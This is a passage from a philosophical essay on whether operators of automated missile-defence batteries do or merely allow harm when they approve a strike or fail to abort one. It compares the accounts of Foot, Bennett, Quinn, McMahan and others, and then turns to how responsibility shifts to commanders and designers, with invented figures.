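There are infinitely many ways of moving, so he compares how specific they are instead of counting them. For each movement that would get the rock into the vehicle's path, there is an equally specific one that looks like a failed attempt, such as a kick that swings just wide. The failed attempts make up as large a share of the possible movements as the successful ones. The remaining movements, such as making a daisy chain, do not resemble an attempt, so the rescues are a small fraction of the whole.

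The battery works the same way. The operator has more ways of not pressing abort than of pressing it, since his finger could land just to the left of the button or he could drink his tea instead. As an invented example, suppose his only options are to touch one of 400 equal patches on the console. In exception-based mode, one patch aborts the launch and the other 399 let it go ahead, so if he touches one of the 399, he allows the launch. In consent-based mode, one patch starts the launch and the other 399 do not, so if he touches that one, he makes the launch happen.

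Bennett compares his test with one he develops from the work of another philosopher, Alan Donagan. The second test is whether the harm would have happened if the person had not exercised his agency at all. If the operator had fainted, the pilot would have lived only under consent-based control, so the operator who approves the strike does harm and the one who leaves the abort button alone allows it. Bennett thinks we speak of "allowing" most confidently when both tests agree. They agree about the ordinary operator in each mode and disagree only about more unusual consoles.

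| What the operator does | Foot, with Woollard's restatement | Bennett | Donagan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves in consent-based mode | Does harm | Does harm | Does harm |
| Lets the countdown run in exception-based mode | Allows harm | Allows harm | Allows harm |
| Presses a launch button just as the countdown is about to end | Does harm | Allows harm | Allows harm |
| Sits relaxed and motionless at a console where any movement aborts | Allows harm | Does harm | Allows harm |

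In an example by Frances Howard-Snyder, an assassin shoots his victim while a second assassin waits to shoot if the first hesitates. The operator with the launch button resembles the first assassin. The victim would have died whatever the first assassin did, so Bennett's test implies that he only allowed the death, which is hard to believe of someone who shot the victim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bennett replied that the first assassin at least brought about a death at that particular time, but Howard-Snyder can change the example so that the second shot would have killed at the same instant. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* attributes the problem to the assumption that whoever does harm must make the difference to whether it happens. On Woollard's restatement of Foot, the operator who presses launch starts the sequence that actually kills the pilot, whatever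 else was about to happen.

The motionless operator is a version of a standard objection to Bennett, in which a result occurs only if Henry keeps perfectly still while dust settles on an electric circuit. Most people think Henry allows the result, but Bennett insists that Henry makes it happen. Bennett suspects that we are misled because staying still rarely has an effect that most movements would prevent.

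Using Bennett's test to excuse the operator raises a deeper difficulty, because the result depends on the size of the abort panel. If the engineers enlarged the panel from one patch to 200, half the patches would lead to a launch, and the operator's conduct would count as neither doing nor allowing harm. If they enlarged it to 399, an operator who touched the remaining patch would be doing harm. The size of the panel can hardly determine whether the operator killed someone. Bennett agrees, and thinks it obvious that the moral status of someone's conduct cannot depend on how many other movements would have had the same result.

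Bennett also explains why killing usually seems worse than letting die. A harm is probably easy to avoid if most of the things a person might do would avoid it, and probably harder if only a few would. An operator can avoid a wrongful approval by doing almost anything else, but to avoid a wrongful launch by default he has to spot the mistake and find the abort button within 15 seconds. This gives him a better excuse when he is busy, but none when he knows the aircraft is friendly and his hand is resting on the button.

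The fact that the pilot would also have died if the operator had fainted does little to help the operator's defence. An operator who has fainted exercises no agency, so we can learn nothing about his conduct from the death. An operator who is awake could have prevented it, and Bennett thinks only confused thinking could make the two seem alike.

### Why starting a death might be harder to justify

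If the difference matters, the reason must be something other than the number of movements. Foot explains it by distinguishing two kinds of rights. We have rights that others not interfere with us, and sometimes rights to their goods or services. It typically takes more to justify interfering with someone than to justify withholding help. The fighter pilot has a right not to be shot down, which the operator would violate by firing through the fighter to save the transport. When the operator has time to stop only one of two launches, the five people's claims to his help outweigh the pilot's.

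This gives Foot a reply to Rachels's bathtub cases. She accepts that leaving the child to drown is ordinarily as bad as pushing him under, because both charity and the special care we owe to children require the man to save him. But these are different kinds of wrong, so they can be equally bad in one case and not in another, where something outweighs the claim to help and not the claim against interference. She adds that someone who lets a beggar die to get his body for medical research cannot defend himself by saying that he did not start the death. The jealous operator, who also aims at a death, has no better defence. Foot therefore agrees with Rachels about the operator but rejects Rachels's conclusion.

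She does not say why rights against interference should be stronger, but Quinn argues that otherwise our bodies would not be ours. Suppose people may injure or kill a man whenever others would gain more than he would lose. His safety then depends on that comparison, and his own wishes never decide the matter. Quinn concludes that his body would in effect belong to the community, "to be dealt with according to its best overall interest". Likewise, if an operator may shoot down a friendly pilot whenever that saves two people on the ground, the pilot has no real say over his own life.

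Howard-Snyder thinks Quinn shows at most that people need some rights that can outweigh other people's greater needs, not that these must be rights against being harmed rather than rights to be helped. She objects that, for all he says, we could give priority to rights concerning the upper half of the body.

Woollard's *If This Is My Body* (2013) tries to fill the gap by arguing that something belongs to a person only if his needs count for more than other people's in deciding what happens to it. He therefore needs protection against imposition, meaning the intrusion of other people's actions or needs on what is his. In her example, Bob will die of a snake bite unless he reaches hospital. He may not push a boulder onto Victor to clear his road, since that would intrude on Victor's body. But he may refuse to drive his car into the path of a boulder already rolling towards Victor, because a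 duty to do so would let Victor's need intrude on Bob's car and, in this case, his life.

Woollard also provides a way to tell whether someone's behaviour belongs to the fatal sequence, which Foot's account lacked. A positive fact, such as that Bob pushed the boulder, can be part of a sequence, while a negative fact, such as that no wall stood in its way, is normally only a background condition. It is a positive fact that the operator pressed approve and a negative fact that he did not press abort, so he does harm in consent-based mode and only allows it in exception-based mode.

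Her justification explains well why the pilot needs protection from the operator who approves the strike, but less well why the operator who can abort it should be free to let the countdown run. Bob's refusal protects his life and his car, while an abort requires the operator only to move one finger. The button belongs to the army, which has put the operator there to use it. A duty to abort therefore takes over very little that is his own, and it is hard to see it as an imposition unless pressing the button would put him in danger or keep him from saving someone else.

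### A window too short to use

An operator who fails to abort may have a different defence, that he could not have done otherwise. Fischer (1986), in *Responsibility and Failure*, argued that this defence works for omissions and not for acts. He imagines that scientists have put a device in Jones's brain that would force him to rescue a drowning child if he showed any sign of walking on. Jones decides on the rescue himself, so the device never operates. Jones could not have done otherwise, but he deserves praise. In a second case there is no device, and Jones walks on, unaware that sharks in the water would have eaten him before he reached the child. Fischer thinks Jones is responsible for not trying to save the child but not for failing to save the child, because he could not have succeeded.

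Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed cases like these in a 1991 paper. Harry Frankfurt, who devised the original examples of people who are responsible for acts they could not avoid, replied in 1994. He agreed that the man is not responsible for failing to save the child when sharks would have stopped him, but denied that this is because he could not have saved the child. Suppose the water is safe, but if the man had started to consider a rescue, an irresistible desire to do something else would have made him stop considering it. He never considers it, and walks on because he is lazy. He could not have saved the child, but Frankfurt thinks he is as responsible for his failure as the rescuer is for the rescue.

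Others sided with Frankfurt. Fischer's (1997) *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions* discusses Alison McIntyre's case of a forest ranger who decides not to light a backfire that would stop a forest fire. If his matches are wet and his fuel has leaked away, he seems not to be responsible for failing to stop the fire. He does seem responsible if a neurologist would have changed his mind had he seriously considered lighting the backfire, but never had to intervene. McIntyre and Randolph Clarke explain the difference by asking whether the person would have succeeded if he had decided to act and tried. Fischer had by then given up the asymmetry between acts and omissions and argued that responsibility for acts and omissions alike does not require the ability to do otherwise, although he later returned to a narrower version of his old view.

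The dispute can be applied to the battery using three cases that differ in the obstacle the operator faces. In each, he recognises a friendly aircraft and chooses to let it be destroyed.

- A wire has broken, so the abort button does nothing.
- The button works, but his superior would cancel any abort.
- The button works and nobody would interfere, but if he had begun to consider aborting he would have frozen in panic.

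*The Frankfurt Cases and Responsibility for Omissions* sets out a two-step argument about the drowning child. If the man is not responsible when there are sharks in the water, he is not responsible when the sharks are in a pen and someone would release them if he dived in. And if he is not responsible then, he is not responsible when only his own state of mind would have stopped him. Someone who would excuse the operator with the broken wire but not the one who would have panicked must reject one of these steps. On McIntyre and Clarke's view, the second step fails, because an attempt to abort would have worked in the panic case.

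An abort window that is too short can have the same effect as the broken wire. If the battery gives a tenth of a second's warning, the operator cannot act in time to stop the launch, and both Fischer and Frankfurt would say that he is not responsible for failing to stop it. A 2-second window is less simple if he needs 5 seconds to read the track. He could hit abort without looking, but he would have to do the same at every alert, and at the error rate in the earlier calculation he would let through 49 missiles for each friendly aircraft he saved. He could not abort this launch on the ground that the target was friendly, because he had no time to find that out. His excuse is then that he could not have known, which does not depend on any asymmetry between acts and omissions.

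Lack of time is also a better excuse for the operator in veto-based mode, because aborting takes time and holding fire does not. An operator in consent-based mode who approves a strike after 2 seconds cannot say that he had no chance to avoid it. He can only say that he had to risk a wrong strike because the track might have been a missile.

Even when an operator is not responsible for failing to stop a strike, because he could not have stopped it, he may be no less to blame. Fischer compares two men who see a mugging and cannot be bothered to call the police, one of whom does not know that his phone line has been cut. The man with the cut line is responsible only for failing to try to call, but Fischer thinks both deserve equal blame, since they had the same motive and made the same choice. Similarly, if the jealous operator did not know that his wire was broken, he is not responsible for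 failing to save the pilot, but he is as much to blame as if the wire had worked.

Frankfurt's examples also don't justify blaming an operator who trusts the computer so much that he never thinks of aborting. The obstacle in those examples plays no part in what the person does, whereas the operator's trust keeps him from questioning the alert. Whether he is to blame then depends on why he trusts the computer, and training that taught him never to doubt it would be a better excuse than laziness. Clarke (2011), in *Omissions, Responsibility, and Symmetry*, considers whether responsibility for an omission can be basic or must come from an earlier act. If it must, we would have to look for the operator's fault before the alert, for instance in a decision to skip the training on how the computer fails.

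### A danger that his own side made

A weakness of the comparison with a rolling boulder or a drowning child is that the operator's own army built, bought and activated the battery and put him in charge of it, whereas nobody aimed the boulder. Foot says a person allows a death when the sequence "did not start by our agency". If "our" refers to the operator, he allows the pilot's death, but if it refers to the crew or the army, he belongs to the group that is killing the pilot.

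Frances Kamm's account of letting die supports the objection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that someone we let die loses only life he would have had through our help. A drowning swimmer fits this, since he would die without a rescuer. The pilot, however, would have flown home safely if the army had left the battery switched off. He needs the operator's help only because of what the operator's side has done. But Kamm's condition still holds if we consider only the operator's own efforts.

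Bennett separates the question of whether a harm came about through a person's own intervention from the question of whether, if he merely failed to stop it, somebody else's act or a natural process produced it. He is inclined to think that neither matters morally. Defenders of the doctrine of doing and allowing can accept this separation and say that the army does harm when the battery fires, while the operator who fails to stop it does not, just as a soldier who watches his comrades shoot a prisoner has not shot him. Both the operator and the soldier may still have a much stronger duty to intervene than a passer-by would.

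Quinn's own account is a problem for this reply. He holds that a person can kill without acting if an object acts as his agent. His example is a train passenger who could stop the train before it hits someone tied to the track, but lets it run because he wants to reach his destination. Quinn thinks this passenger kills the person. If the passenger had another reason for not stopping the train, and would not have minded if someone else had stopped it, he would only have let the person die.

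On this test, some operators who fail to abort kill the pilot rather than merely allow the death. The jealous operator kills the pilot because he wants the battery to destroy the aircraft. The honest operator who mistakes the aircraft for a missile also lets the battery fire because he wants it to hit what is on his screen, so he seems to kill the pilot too, though by mistake. An operator who is busy with other alerts has no such purpose for this launch and would be glad if a colleague aborted it, so he only allows the death. If Quinn is right about the train, then, the claim that failing to abort is merely allowing harm is secure only for strikes that the operator never examined.

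One could resist this by denying that the train passenger kills. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* objects that Quinn does not explain his main distinction between action and inaction, so his verdict on a mixed case like the train rests largely on intuition. Woollard (2023), as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that how the doctrine applies to people who use machines depends partly on norms and conventions that do not exist yet. If so, an army could influence how the doctrine applies to its operators by what it tells them their silence means.

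### From wrongness to blame

Quinn's remarks about motive and expected harm implied that approving a strike need not be more blameworthy than failing to abort one when neither is justified, even if approving is harder to justify. Defenders of the asymmetry can concede this because the doctrine still affects whether someone did wrong. The operator who lets the fighter go to save the transport does nothing wrong. An operator who fires through the fighter for the same reason violates the pilot's right, if the doctrine is true, although his good motive may leave him with little blame.

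Samuel Scheffler argues, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reconstruction, that people who hold themselves to moral requirements see themselves as regulating their own conduct. On this view, regulating one's conduct is something one does, not something one lets happen, so they must accept a special responsibility for what they do. This favours the operator who fails to abort less than it seems to, because an operator who studies the track and decides not to press abort is regulating his conduct as much as one who decides to press approve.

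## The view that it depends on who set the weapon going

Some philosophers think that whether an operator does harm or allows it depends on facts about the operator, such as what he did earlier and what he intends, and not on the weapon's control mode. An operator who studies the track and doesn't press the abort button may have switched the battery to veto-based mode himself an hour earlier, and he may be hoping for the launch. On this view, two operators could watch the same countdown without aborting the launch, and one would kill the pilot while the other would only fail to save him.

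### Two trains

Quinn's train comes from two cases he called Rescue III and Rescue IV. In Rescue III, we are hurrying by special train to save five people who will soon die. The driver has left the locomotive for a moment and we have just taken over. The train is on automatic control, so we need do nothing to keep it going. Then we see someone stuck on the track ahead. If we brake, we will reach the five too late. In Rescue IV, an explosion on the train has badly wounded five passengers. Stopping the train is complicated and would take time, so we set it on automatic forward and rush back to help them. While treating them, we learn that a man is stuck on the track far ahead, and we have to choose between him and the passengers.

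In both cases, one person dies and five live if we do nothing about the train. Quinn thinks we may let it run on in Rescue IV but not in Rescue III. In Rescue III, we need the train to go forward to reach the five. In Rescue IV, the five are already on board, and the rescue would go just as well if the brakes came on by accident.

This fits Quinn's definition, on which a person does harm if his most direct contribution to the harm is an action, either his own or an object's. One contribution is less direct than another if it explains the harm only by explaining the other. If a man drives off to save five people and leaves one to drown, his driving explains the death only because it explains why he did not save the one. His failure to save him is therefore the more direct contribution, and he allows the death. In Rescue III, by contrast, we want the train to do what it does, so Quinn counts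 its action as our contribution.

We want the train to keep moving, but we do not want the man on the track to die, and we would be relieved if he got free. For the same reason, on this account the honest operator who mistakes the aircraft for a missile does harm, as well as the jealous one.

On Quinn's account, how sure the operator has to be depends on why he lets the countdown run. Suppose the chance that the target is friendly is 10 per cent, and the highest acceptable chance is 5 per cent for approving a strike and 20 per cent for letting a countdown run, the invented limits used in the discussion of blame. If the operator lets the countdown run because he wants the track destroyed, he does harm on Quinn's account, so the 5 per cent limit applies and he acts wrongly, just as he would by pressing approve. If he lets it run because he is busy and would not mind if the launch failed, the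 20 per cent limit applies. This result is odd for a defensive weapon. A conscientious operator wants every missile destroyed, so he would nearly always come under the stricter limit, while an operator who did not care what happened to the airfield would have more latitude. Quinn could reply that the indifferent operator is at fault for neglecting his job, whichever limit applies.

It can also be hard to say what an operator wants. Suppose a friendly aircraft is flying close to a real missile, and the abort button cancels every launch the battery is about to make. If the battery is about to launch one interceptor whose blast will destroy both, an operator who wants to stop the missile needs that interceptor to fly, as we need the train to move in Rescue III. If the battery is about to launch one interceptor at each, he needs only the one aimed at the missile and would be glad if the other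 failed, so he merely lets the pilot die. It seems strange for the pilot's rights to depend on the number of interceptors.

Quinn has trouble applying his own test to the trolley problem, in which a bystander can turn a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a track where it will kill one. He argues that a bystander who leaves the switch alone to spare the one must want the trolley to continue past the switch, so the deaths of the five count as the bystander's doing. But the bystander would be just as satisfied if the trolley stopped before it reached the five. Quinn himself gives this reason for saying that we only allow a death in Rescue IV.

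Whether or not one accepts the test, the two train cases count against the idea that activation is what matters. In Rescue III the train is already on automatic control, while in Rescue IV we put it on automatic ourselves, yet Quinn thinks we do harm in the first case and allow it in the second. He adds that he would judge Rescue III the same way if we were the driver, or if we only had access to a brake beside the track.

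### The poisoned teapot

Other cases suggest that a person's earlier acts matter a good deal. In one discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman puts a lethal dose of poison in a teapot in the morning, and a man drinks from that pot at the same time every afternoon. She could still warn him, but she says nothing, and he dies. The philosopher Jason Hanna thinks that by keeping quiet she fails to stop her earlier act from becoming a killing, and that her silence is not itself a killing. An operator who switched the battery to exception-based mode and then lets it fire on a friendly aircraft is in a similar position, because the battery would have held its fire if he had not switched it.

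Hanna uses two choices to test whether her silence is morally like doing harm or like allowing it. First, suppose she can either warn the man or save five strangers from drowning. If her silence would merely allow his death, she should save the five, as anyone should who can rescue either one person or five. But it seems she has to warn the man. Second, suppose five people are about to drink from the pot, and she can reach them in time only by driving over an unconscious stranger lying in the road. If her silence would be doing harm, she would be choosing between killing one person and killing five, and she should drive on. But it seems she may not. Her silence therefore appears to be worse than allowing a death but less bad than causing one.

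The battery's operator could face both choices. Suppose he activated the battery and has time either to abort its launch at a fighter or to warn a transport with five people aboard that it is about to fly into a hillside. By Hanna's first judgement, he has to abort the launch, though someone unconnected to the battery may warn the transport instead. Now suppose the battery is about to shoot down the transport and the abort button is broken. The operator could destroy the interceptor by launching a second one, but the blast would also kill the pilot of a nearby fighter. By Hanna's second judgement, he may not do this, even though he activated the battery.

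Ingmar Persson thinks that defenders of the doctrine of doing and allowing have no good way to explain such cases. If they give special weight to what a person is doing now, the operator is only allowing harm during the countdown, because he activated the battery in the past. Persson sees no reason why the present should matter so much. If they instead give special weight to whatever a person brings about through his own agency, at any time, the pilot's death is of special concern to the operator who activated the battery. Persson finds "repulsive moral self-indulgence" in this, because the operator would care more about his own violations of people's rights than about other people's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hanna argues that reasons for treating the poisoner's silence as worse than allowing harm tend to show that it is as bad as doing harm, and vice versa.

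Persson also describes someone whose finger is on a trigger when she feels a spasm coming on. She could suppress it, but she lets her finger contract, and the gun kills a man. It seems wrong to say that she killed him in the normal way, and more accurate to say that she let herself kill him. Persson argues that it cannot matter morally whether a death is caused by a twitch inside our bodies or by something outside them. An operator in consent-based mode would be in her position if he felt his hand slipping onto the approve button and did not pull it back. If Persson is right, he would be in the same moral position as an operator who sees a countdown running and does not stop it, even though his own finger caused the launch.

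In the current encyclopedia entry, Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Charlotte Unruh end their discussion of these cases by asking defenders of the doctrine to explain why letting oneself do harm matters more than allowing harm but less than doing it. Woollard's idea that a person does harm if his behaviour is part of the fatal sequence gives a partial answer. The woman's poisoning of the tea is part of the sequence, but her failure to warn the man seems to be only a background condition. She therefore does harm in the morning and allows it in the afternoon, but it is still unclear how much the poisoning should count when we judge her failure to warn him.

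Unruh treats these cases as examples of a common situation in which a person contributes to a harm in more than one way. She mentions decisions about whether to limit the climate change that our own past emissions will cause. On this view, the operator who activated the battery made two contributions, and one can judge each by what he knew at the time. He may have had excellent reasons to switch the mode on but none for letting this launch go ahead, or he may have been reckless an hour ago and too busy now to stop the launch.

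The comparison with the teapot is also unfair to most operators, because the woman did something terrible in the morning, whereas an operator who activates a battery during an air raid has usually done nothing wrong. Rescue IV is closer. We set a dangerous machine going for a good reason, and Quinn thinks we may then stay with the five. If his verdict and Hanna's are both right, the woman may have to put her victim before the five drowning strangers because poisoning him was wrong, not just because she started the sequence that will kill him. How much more the activating operator owes the pilot would then depend on how careless the activation was. He would owe much more than his replacement if he had switched the mode on without checking whether any friendly aircraft were due back, and perhaps only a little more if he had checked and the aircraft had come home early.

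### Nets, gallows and triggers

An operator who presses approve in consent-based mode may only be removing an obstacle, even though he seems to be starting something. Suppose one battery's computer sends a firing signal as soon as it classifies a track as hostile, and an electronic lock blocks the signal until the operator presses approve. Pressing the button only opens the lock. In a second battery, the computer sends nothing, and pressing the button sends the signal. The two consoles look the same, and the operator may not know which kind he has.

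Many guns work like the first battery. Jonathan Schaffer pointed out in 2000, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that pulling the trigger fires such a gun essentially by removing a barrier, much like releasing a catch that holds back a spring. This is awkward for Foot, who called removing an obstacle to a harmful sequence "enabling" and classed it as a way of allowing harm. If every such removal counted as enabling, a gunman would merely allow his victim to be hit, and an operator who pressed approve at the first battery would merely allow the strike. Woollard has argued that Foot's account need not be read this way.

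Quinn and Bennett would say that anyone who removes a barrier does harm. That gives the right answer for the gunman but seems wrong in other cases. Suppose a doctor has put one patient on a respirator, and five more arrive who will die without it. If the doctor unplugs the first patient to save the five, he seems only to stop helping that patient.

Jeff McMahan treats removing a barrier to harm as doing harm in some cases and allowing it in others. In his example, a man jumps from a burning building towards a free-standing net that a firefighter has placed below. If the man's enemy pulls the net away, the enemy kills him. But if the firefighter moves it to catch two other people falling from another building, he lets the man die. McMahan proposes that removing a barrier is only allowing harm if the person who removes it also provided it, and it either needs more effort from him to keep working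 or is not yet in operation. Removing any other barrier is doing harm.

An obvious objection is that the enemy is malicious and the firefighter is not, which may distort our judgement. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* replies with two cases in which a man has the same motive. He needs a net to save his wife, who is at the top of another burning building. It is permissible for him to take away his own net, which lets the jumper die, but not to take away a net that belongs to the jumper, which does harm.

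Samuel Rickless disagrees and thinks removing a safety net always counts as allowing harm. He accepts that a hangman who opens the trapdoor kills the prisoner, but says this is because no threat was under way until the hangman pulled the lever.

McMahan's and Rickless's views both imply that an operator who presses the approve button does harm. The lock in the first battery is already holding back the launch when the alert appears, and it does so without effort from anyone, so opening it counts as doing harm by McMahan's conditions. On Rickless's view, the pilot resembles the prisoner on the closed trapdoor, since the lock keeps him safe until the operator opens it. The second battery sends its signal in another way, but this does not change the verdict, so any difference between approving a strike and failing to abort one does not come from the wiring.

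Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland would find this harder to say, because they put removing a barrier to harm in a category of its own, between doing harm and allowing it. They think a person must sacrifice more to avoid doing harm than to avoid removing a barrier to it, and more to avoid removing a barrier than to avoid merely allowing harm. Unless they made an exception for guns and similar devices, an operator at the first battery would have to risk less to avoid a wrongful approval than an operator at the second, for a reason neither could see.

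It might still matter who armed the battery. Suppose that a third console fires the battery unless the operator keeps a lever pressed down. He holds it for ten seconds and then lets go, and the pilot dies. The lever works only through his own effort, so by McMahan's conditions he merely allows the death. That is plausible if somebody else had armed the battery and he held the launch back until his arm gave out, but not if he had armed it himself and was holding the lever until his rival flew into range. The second case is like pulling the pin from a grenade, holding its lever down and letting go at the right moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar criticism of McMahan, whose conditions may imply that a hangman merely allows a death if the trapdoor is his own.

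### Four people within reach of the abort button

Suppose the battery is in exception-based mode and has mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile. The person next to the abort button might be any one of four people. In each case, that person recognises the aircraft with five seconds left, could easily press the button, and does not.

The first is the operator who switched the mode on an hour ago. He is embarrassed to admit that this was a mistake, but he would be relieved if the launch failed. The second took over at the change of watch and found the mode already on. He is afraid to overrule the system but would also be relieved if the launch failed. The third also took over at the change of watch, but he wants the pilot, his rival, dead. The fourth is an electrician who has come to mend a lamp and knows what the button does. He does not want to get involved, though he would be glad if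 somebody else pressed it.

| Person | Bennett and Donagan, who consider only how he behaves during the countdown | Foot, who considers who started the sequence | Quinn, who considers whether he wants the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activated the mode | Allows harm | Does harm, if activation started the sequence | Allows harm |
| Inherited the mode | Allows harm | Allows harm | Allows harm |
| Inherited it and wants the strike | Allows harm | Allows harm | Does harm |
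| Visitor | Allows harm | Allows harm | Allows harm |

On each of the accounts, the frightened operator and the electrician only allow harm. Most of us would still think worse of the operator, but that is because it was his job to stop the launch.

Two arguments nevertheless support judging the frightened operator more like the man he relieved. Foot held that the driver in her original trolley case had to choose between killing one person and killing five, so he would kill the five if he did not steer away. Judith Jarvis Thomson later replaced the driver with a bystander at a switch, who would only let the five die by doing nothing. If the man on watch is in charge of the battery as the driver is in charge of the trolley, he kills the pilot by not aborting, but the electrician does not. The other argument comes from McMahan, who thinks that people sometimes act as a team, so that it does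 not matter whether the firefighter who put up the net moves it or a colleague does. If the battery crew is a team in this sense, the second operator cannot disown the activation merely because it happened before his watch.

An army could settle some of this through its handover procedure. If the battery stayed in exception-based mode by default at the change of watch, the new operator would inherit that mode. If the battery reverted to consent-based mode unless he turned a key, he would be activating exception-based mode himself by turning it, and would have to decide whether the conditions that had justified that mode an hour earlier still held.

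People can do harm that would have happened without them. Howard-Snyder describes a Gestapo officer who tortures a prisoner to death, though a colleague would have done the same thing in the same way if the officer had stayed at home with a sore throat. The officer plainly kills the prisoner all the same. The first operator might likewise say that somebody else would have switched the mode on if he had not, perhaps because standing orders required it during a raid, but this would not clear him of doing harm. The orders may give him a good reason for activating the battery, but they do not show that he did not do it.

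Quinn disagrees with everyone else in the table about the jealous operator. The dispute matters less for this operator than for the others, because even those who think he only allows the death don't accept his motive as a defence. It would matter more for an operator who wanted the launch for a respectable reason, such as saving the airfield from a real missile beside the aircraft. If the electrician were the jealous rival, Quinn would say that he did harm too, since a person who merely has access to the brake can use the train for his own ends, just as the driver can.

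## The view that responsibility moves to commanders and designers

The frightened operator who inherited exception-based mode at the change of watch can say that other people made the decisions that mattered. A commander activated the battery, and long before that, engineers had decided how many seconds the operator would have and what he would see in that time. Some writers conclude that exception-based control moves responsibility for wrongful strikes away from the operator and towards these people. Their argument has three steps, about the commander's decision, the designers' decisions, and how lawyers trace a harm back through the people who contributed to it.

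### The last decision to fire

In consent-based mode, the operator who presses approve is the last person to decide in favour of a strike. In exception-based mode, that person is whoever activated the battery, perhaps an hour earlier and with no particular target in mind. Anyone who comes later can only stop a strike or let it go ahead.

In an essay for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, the international lawyer Lena Trabucco gives the example of a drone that detects what it classifies as enemy forces in a vehicle 15 seconds from a residential area. The drone sends its operators a request to authorise a strike. With three seconds left, the operator is still thinking. With one second left, the drone has received neither an approval nor a rejection, and it fires, killing six noncombatants. Trabucco thinks it is a mistake to ask only whether the operator had meaningful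 control. She also asks about the developers, and about the campaign planner who brought the drone into the area and authorised it to strike in remote places. The planner made the last decision in favour of firing, since the operator never made one.

A commander cannot escape responsibility by choosing consent-based mode instead. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, an American defence institute in Hawaii, argues that a commander can also be at fault for refusing to use a machine. If he knowingly picks a slower or less discriminating human process when a more precise machine is available, he accepts harm that he could foresee and avoid. In the earlier 1,000-alert calculation, he must answer either for firing on six more friendly aircraft or for letting through 294 more missiles, depending on the mode he chooses.

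### What the designer decides

The operator in Trabucco's example received a request for authorisation, so he could reasonably have thought that the drone would wait for his answer. The drone was an exception-based weapon, but its screen made it look consent-based, and whoever designed the screen bears some responsibility for that. Trabucco also points out that operators may respond differently to a display reading "95 per cent enemy" than to one that emphasises the 5 per cent chance of a mistake, although the information is the same.

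Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* makes a broader version of this argument. Developers choose the training data, so they affect which targets a weapon tends to misidentify. They also design the interface, which can overload operators or bias them towards one answer. The essay concludes that operators in some ways have the least control of anyone involved.

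The calculation gave 13 wrongful strikes under exception-based control. The table changes one assumption at a time to show how much other people's decisions can matter. The new figures, like the old ones, are invented.

| Change | Who can make it | Wrongful strikes per 1,000 alerts |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 13 |
| The operator assesses 90 per cent of alerts in time, not 70 | Designers, by lengthening the window; commanders, by adding operators | 11 |
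| The operator spots 80 per cent of the errors he assesses, not 50 | Designers, with a clearer display; instructors | About 9 |
| The computer misidentifies 1 per cent of alerts, not 2 | Designers; commanders, by activating the battery only when few friendly aircraft are near | 6 or 7 |
| The battery holds fire by default | The commander | 7, but 294 more missiles get through |

The operator can only try harder within the limits that commanders and designers set. If the designer gives him a longer window, he can assess four more of the friendly aircraft, but he spots the error in only two of those cases and misjudges the other two. Two more pilots live, but the designer's choice also makes the operator answerable for two mistaken strikes that nobody would have examined in the shorter window.

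### Acts that break the chain

Courts often begin by asking whether a harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct. Many people meet this test for any harm, so courts then decide which of them to hold legally responsible. CLIC's *Legal causation*, a Hong Kong guide for the public, explains that an intervening act can free an earlier wrongdoer from liability if it was independent and potent enough. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, whose *Causation in the Law* is the classic work on the subject, thought that a later act typically has this effect if it is free, deliberate and informed. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, identifies choice and abnormality as Hart and Honoré's two main principles and argues that recent experimental psychology supports both.

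The jealous operator in consent-based mode is an example. The pilot would have lived if the commander had never switched the battery on, but the operator then freely chose to kill a man he recognised. That choice breaks the causal chain between the commander's act and the death, and few people would say that the commander killed the pilot.

In exception-based mode, the same operator does nothing. Stark (2025), in *Omissions, Non-Interventions and Causation*, examines the view of Andrew Simester, another criminal lawyer, that an omission can cause a harm but cannot relieve anyone else of having caused it. In Stark's example, a man slashes a victim with a knife, and the wound becomes infected. The victim's doctor, who is his enemy, withholds the antibiotics that would have saved him. On Simester's view, the attacker and the doctor have both caused the death, despite the doctor's malice. Likewise,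 the jealous operator and the commander who activated the battery would both have caused the pilot's death.

Simester also explains when a harm can be traced back to a person even though its immediate cause was natural. In a New Zealand case, a man assaulted a woman and left her, unconscious or nearly so, on a beach below the tide line, where she drowned. The law attributed her death to him because it was reasonably foreseeable that the tide would come in. It would not have done so in this way if he had left her above the tide line and an abnormally high tide had reached her. A commander who activates the battery when friendly aircraft are due back resembles the man in the actual case. If he has checked that the sky should be empty and an aircraft strays in after its navigation fails, his position is closer to the hypothetical one.

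Stark is not yet convinced that an omission can never relieve an earlier actor of responsibility. He would keep the usual method, in which courts can always release someone whose conduct was a but-for cause. Michael Moore, a philosopher of law, goes much further than Simester in the opposite direction from Stark and says that omissions are "literally nothing at all" and so cause nothing. On Moore's view, only the commander and the designers would have caused the pilot's death in exception-based mode, although the operator might still be responsible because he had a duty to prevent it.

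The legal contrast between consent-based and veto-based control is narrower than it looks. An operator who approves a strike because he mistakes an aircraft for a missile acts freely but without knowing the most important fact, so his approval is unlikely to count as an intervening act. His approval was also not independent of the commander, who put him at the console to approve strikes. American tort law does not excuse people merely because someone else later acted wrongly. Goldberg and Zipursky (2009), in *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort*, quote a rule that conduct can be careless if it "foreseeably combines with or permits" another person's improper conduct. Their example is a man who hands his car keys to someone he knows is very drunk. A commander who gives the approve button to an exhausted or untrained operator is in much the same position. The contrast is therefore clearest when the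 operator knows that the strike is wrong, which is probably the rarest case.

### Six strikes that nobody examined

Unexamined strikes are a better argument for moving responsibility to commanders and designers, and this argument does not depend on any special rule about omissions. The operator in the calculation behaved the same way in both modes, so only the default, which he did not choose, led the battery to fire at the six aircraft.

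No one makes a further decision between the commander's choice and these six strikes. If exception-based control moves responsibility, it does so first of all for the strikes it adds.

The commander may still have done nothing wrong, since many commanders would rightly refuse to let 49 missiles through for each friendly aircraft saved. He must then explain the six deaths, as a surgeon must explain a death during a risky operation, but a good explanation would clear him of blame.

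### Miller's three kinds of supervised weapon

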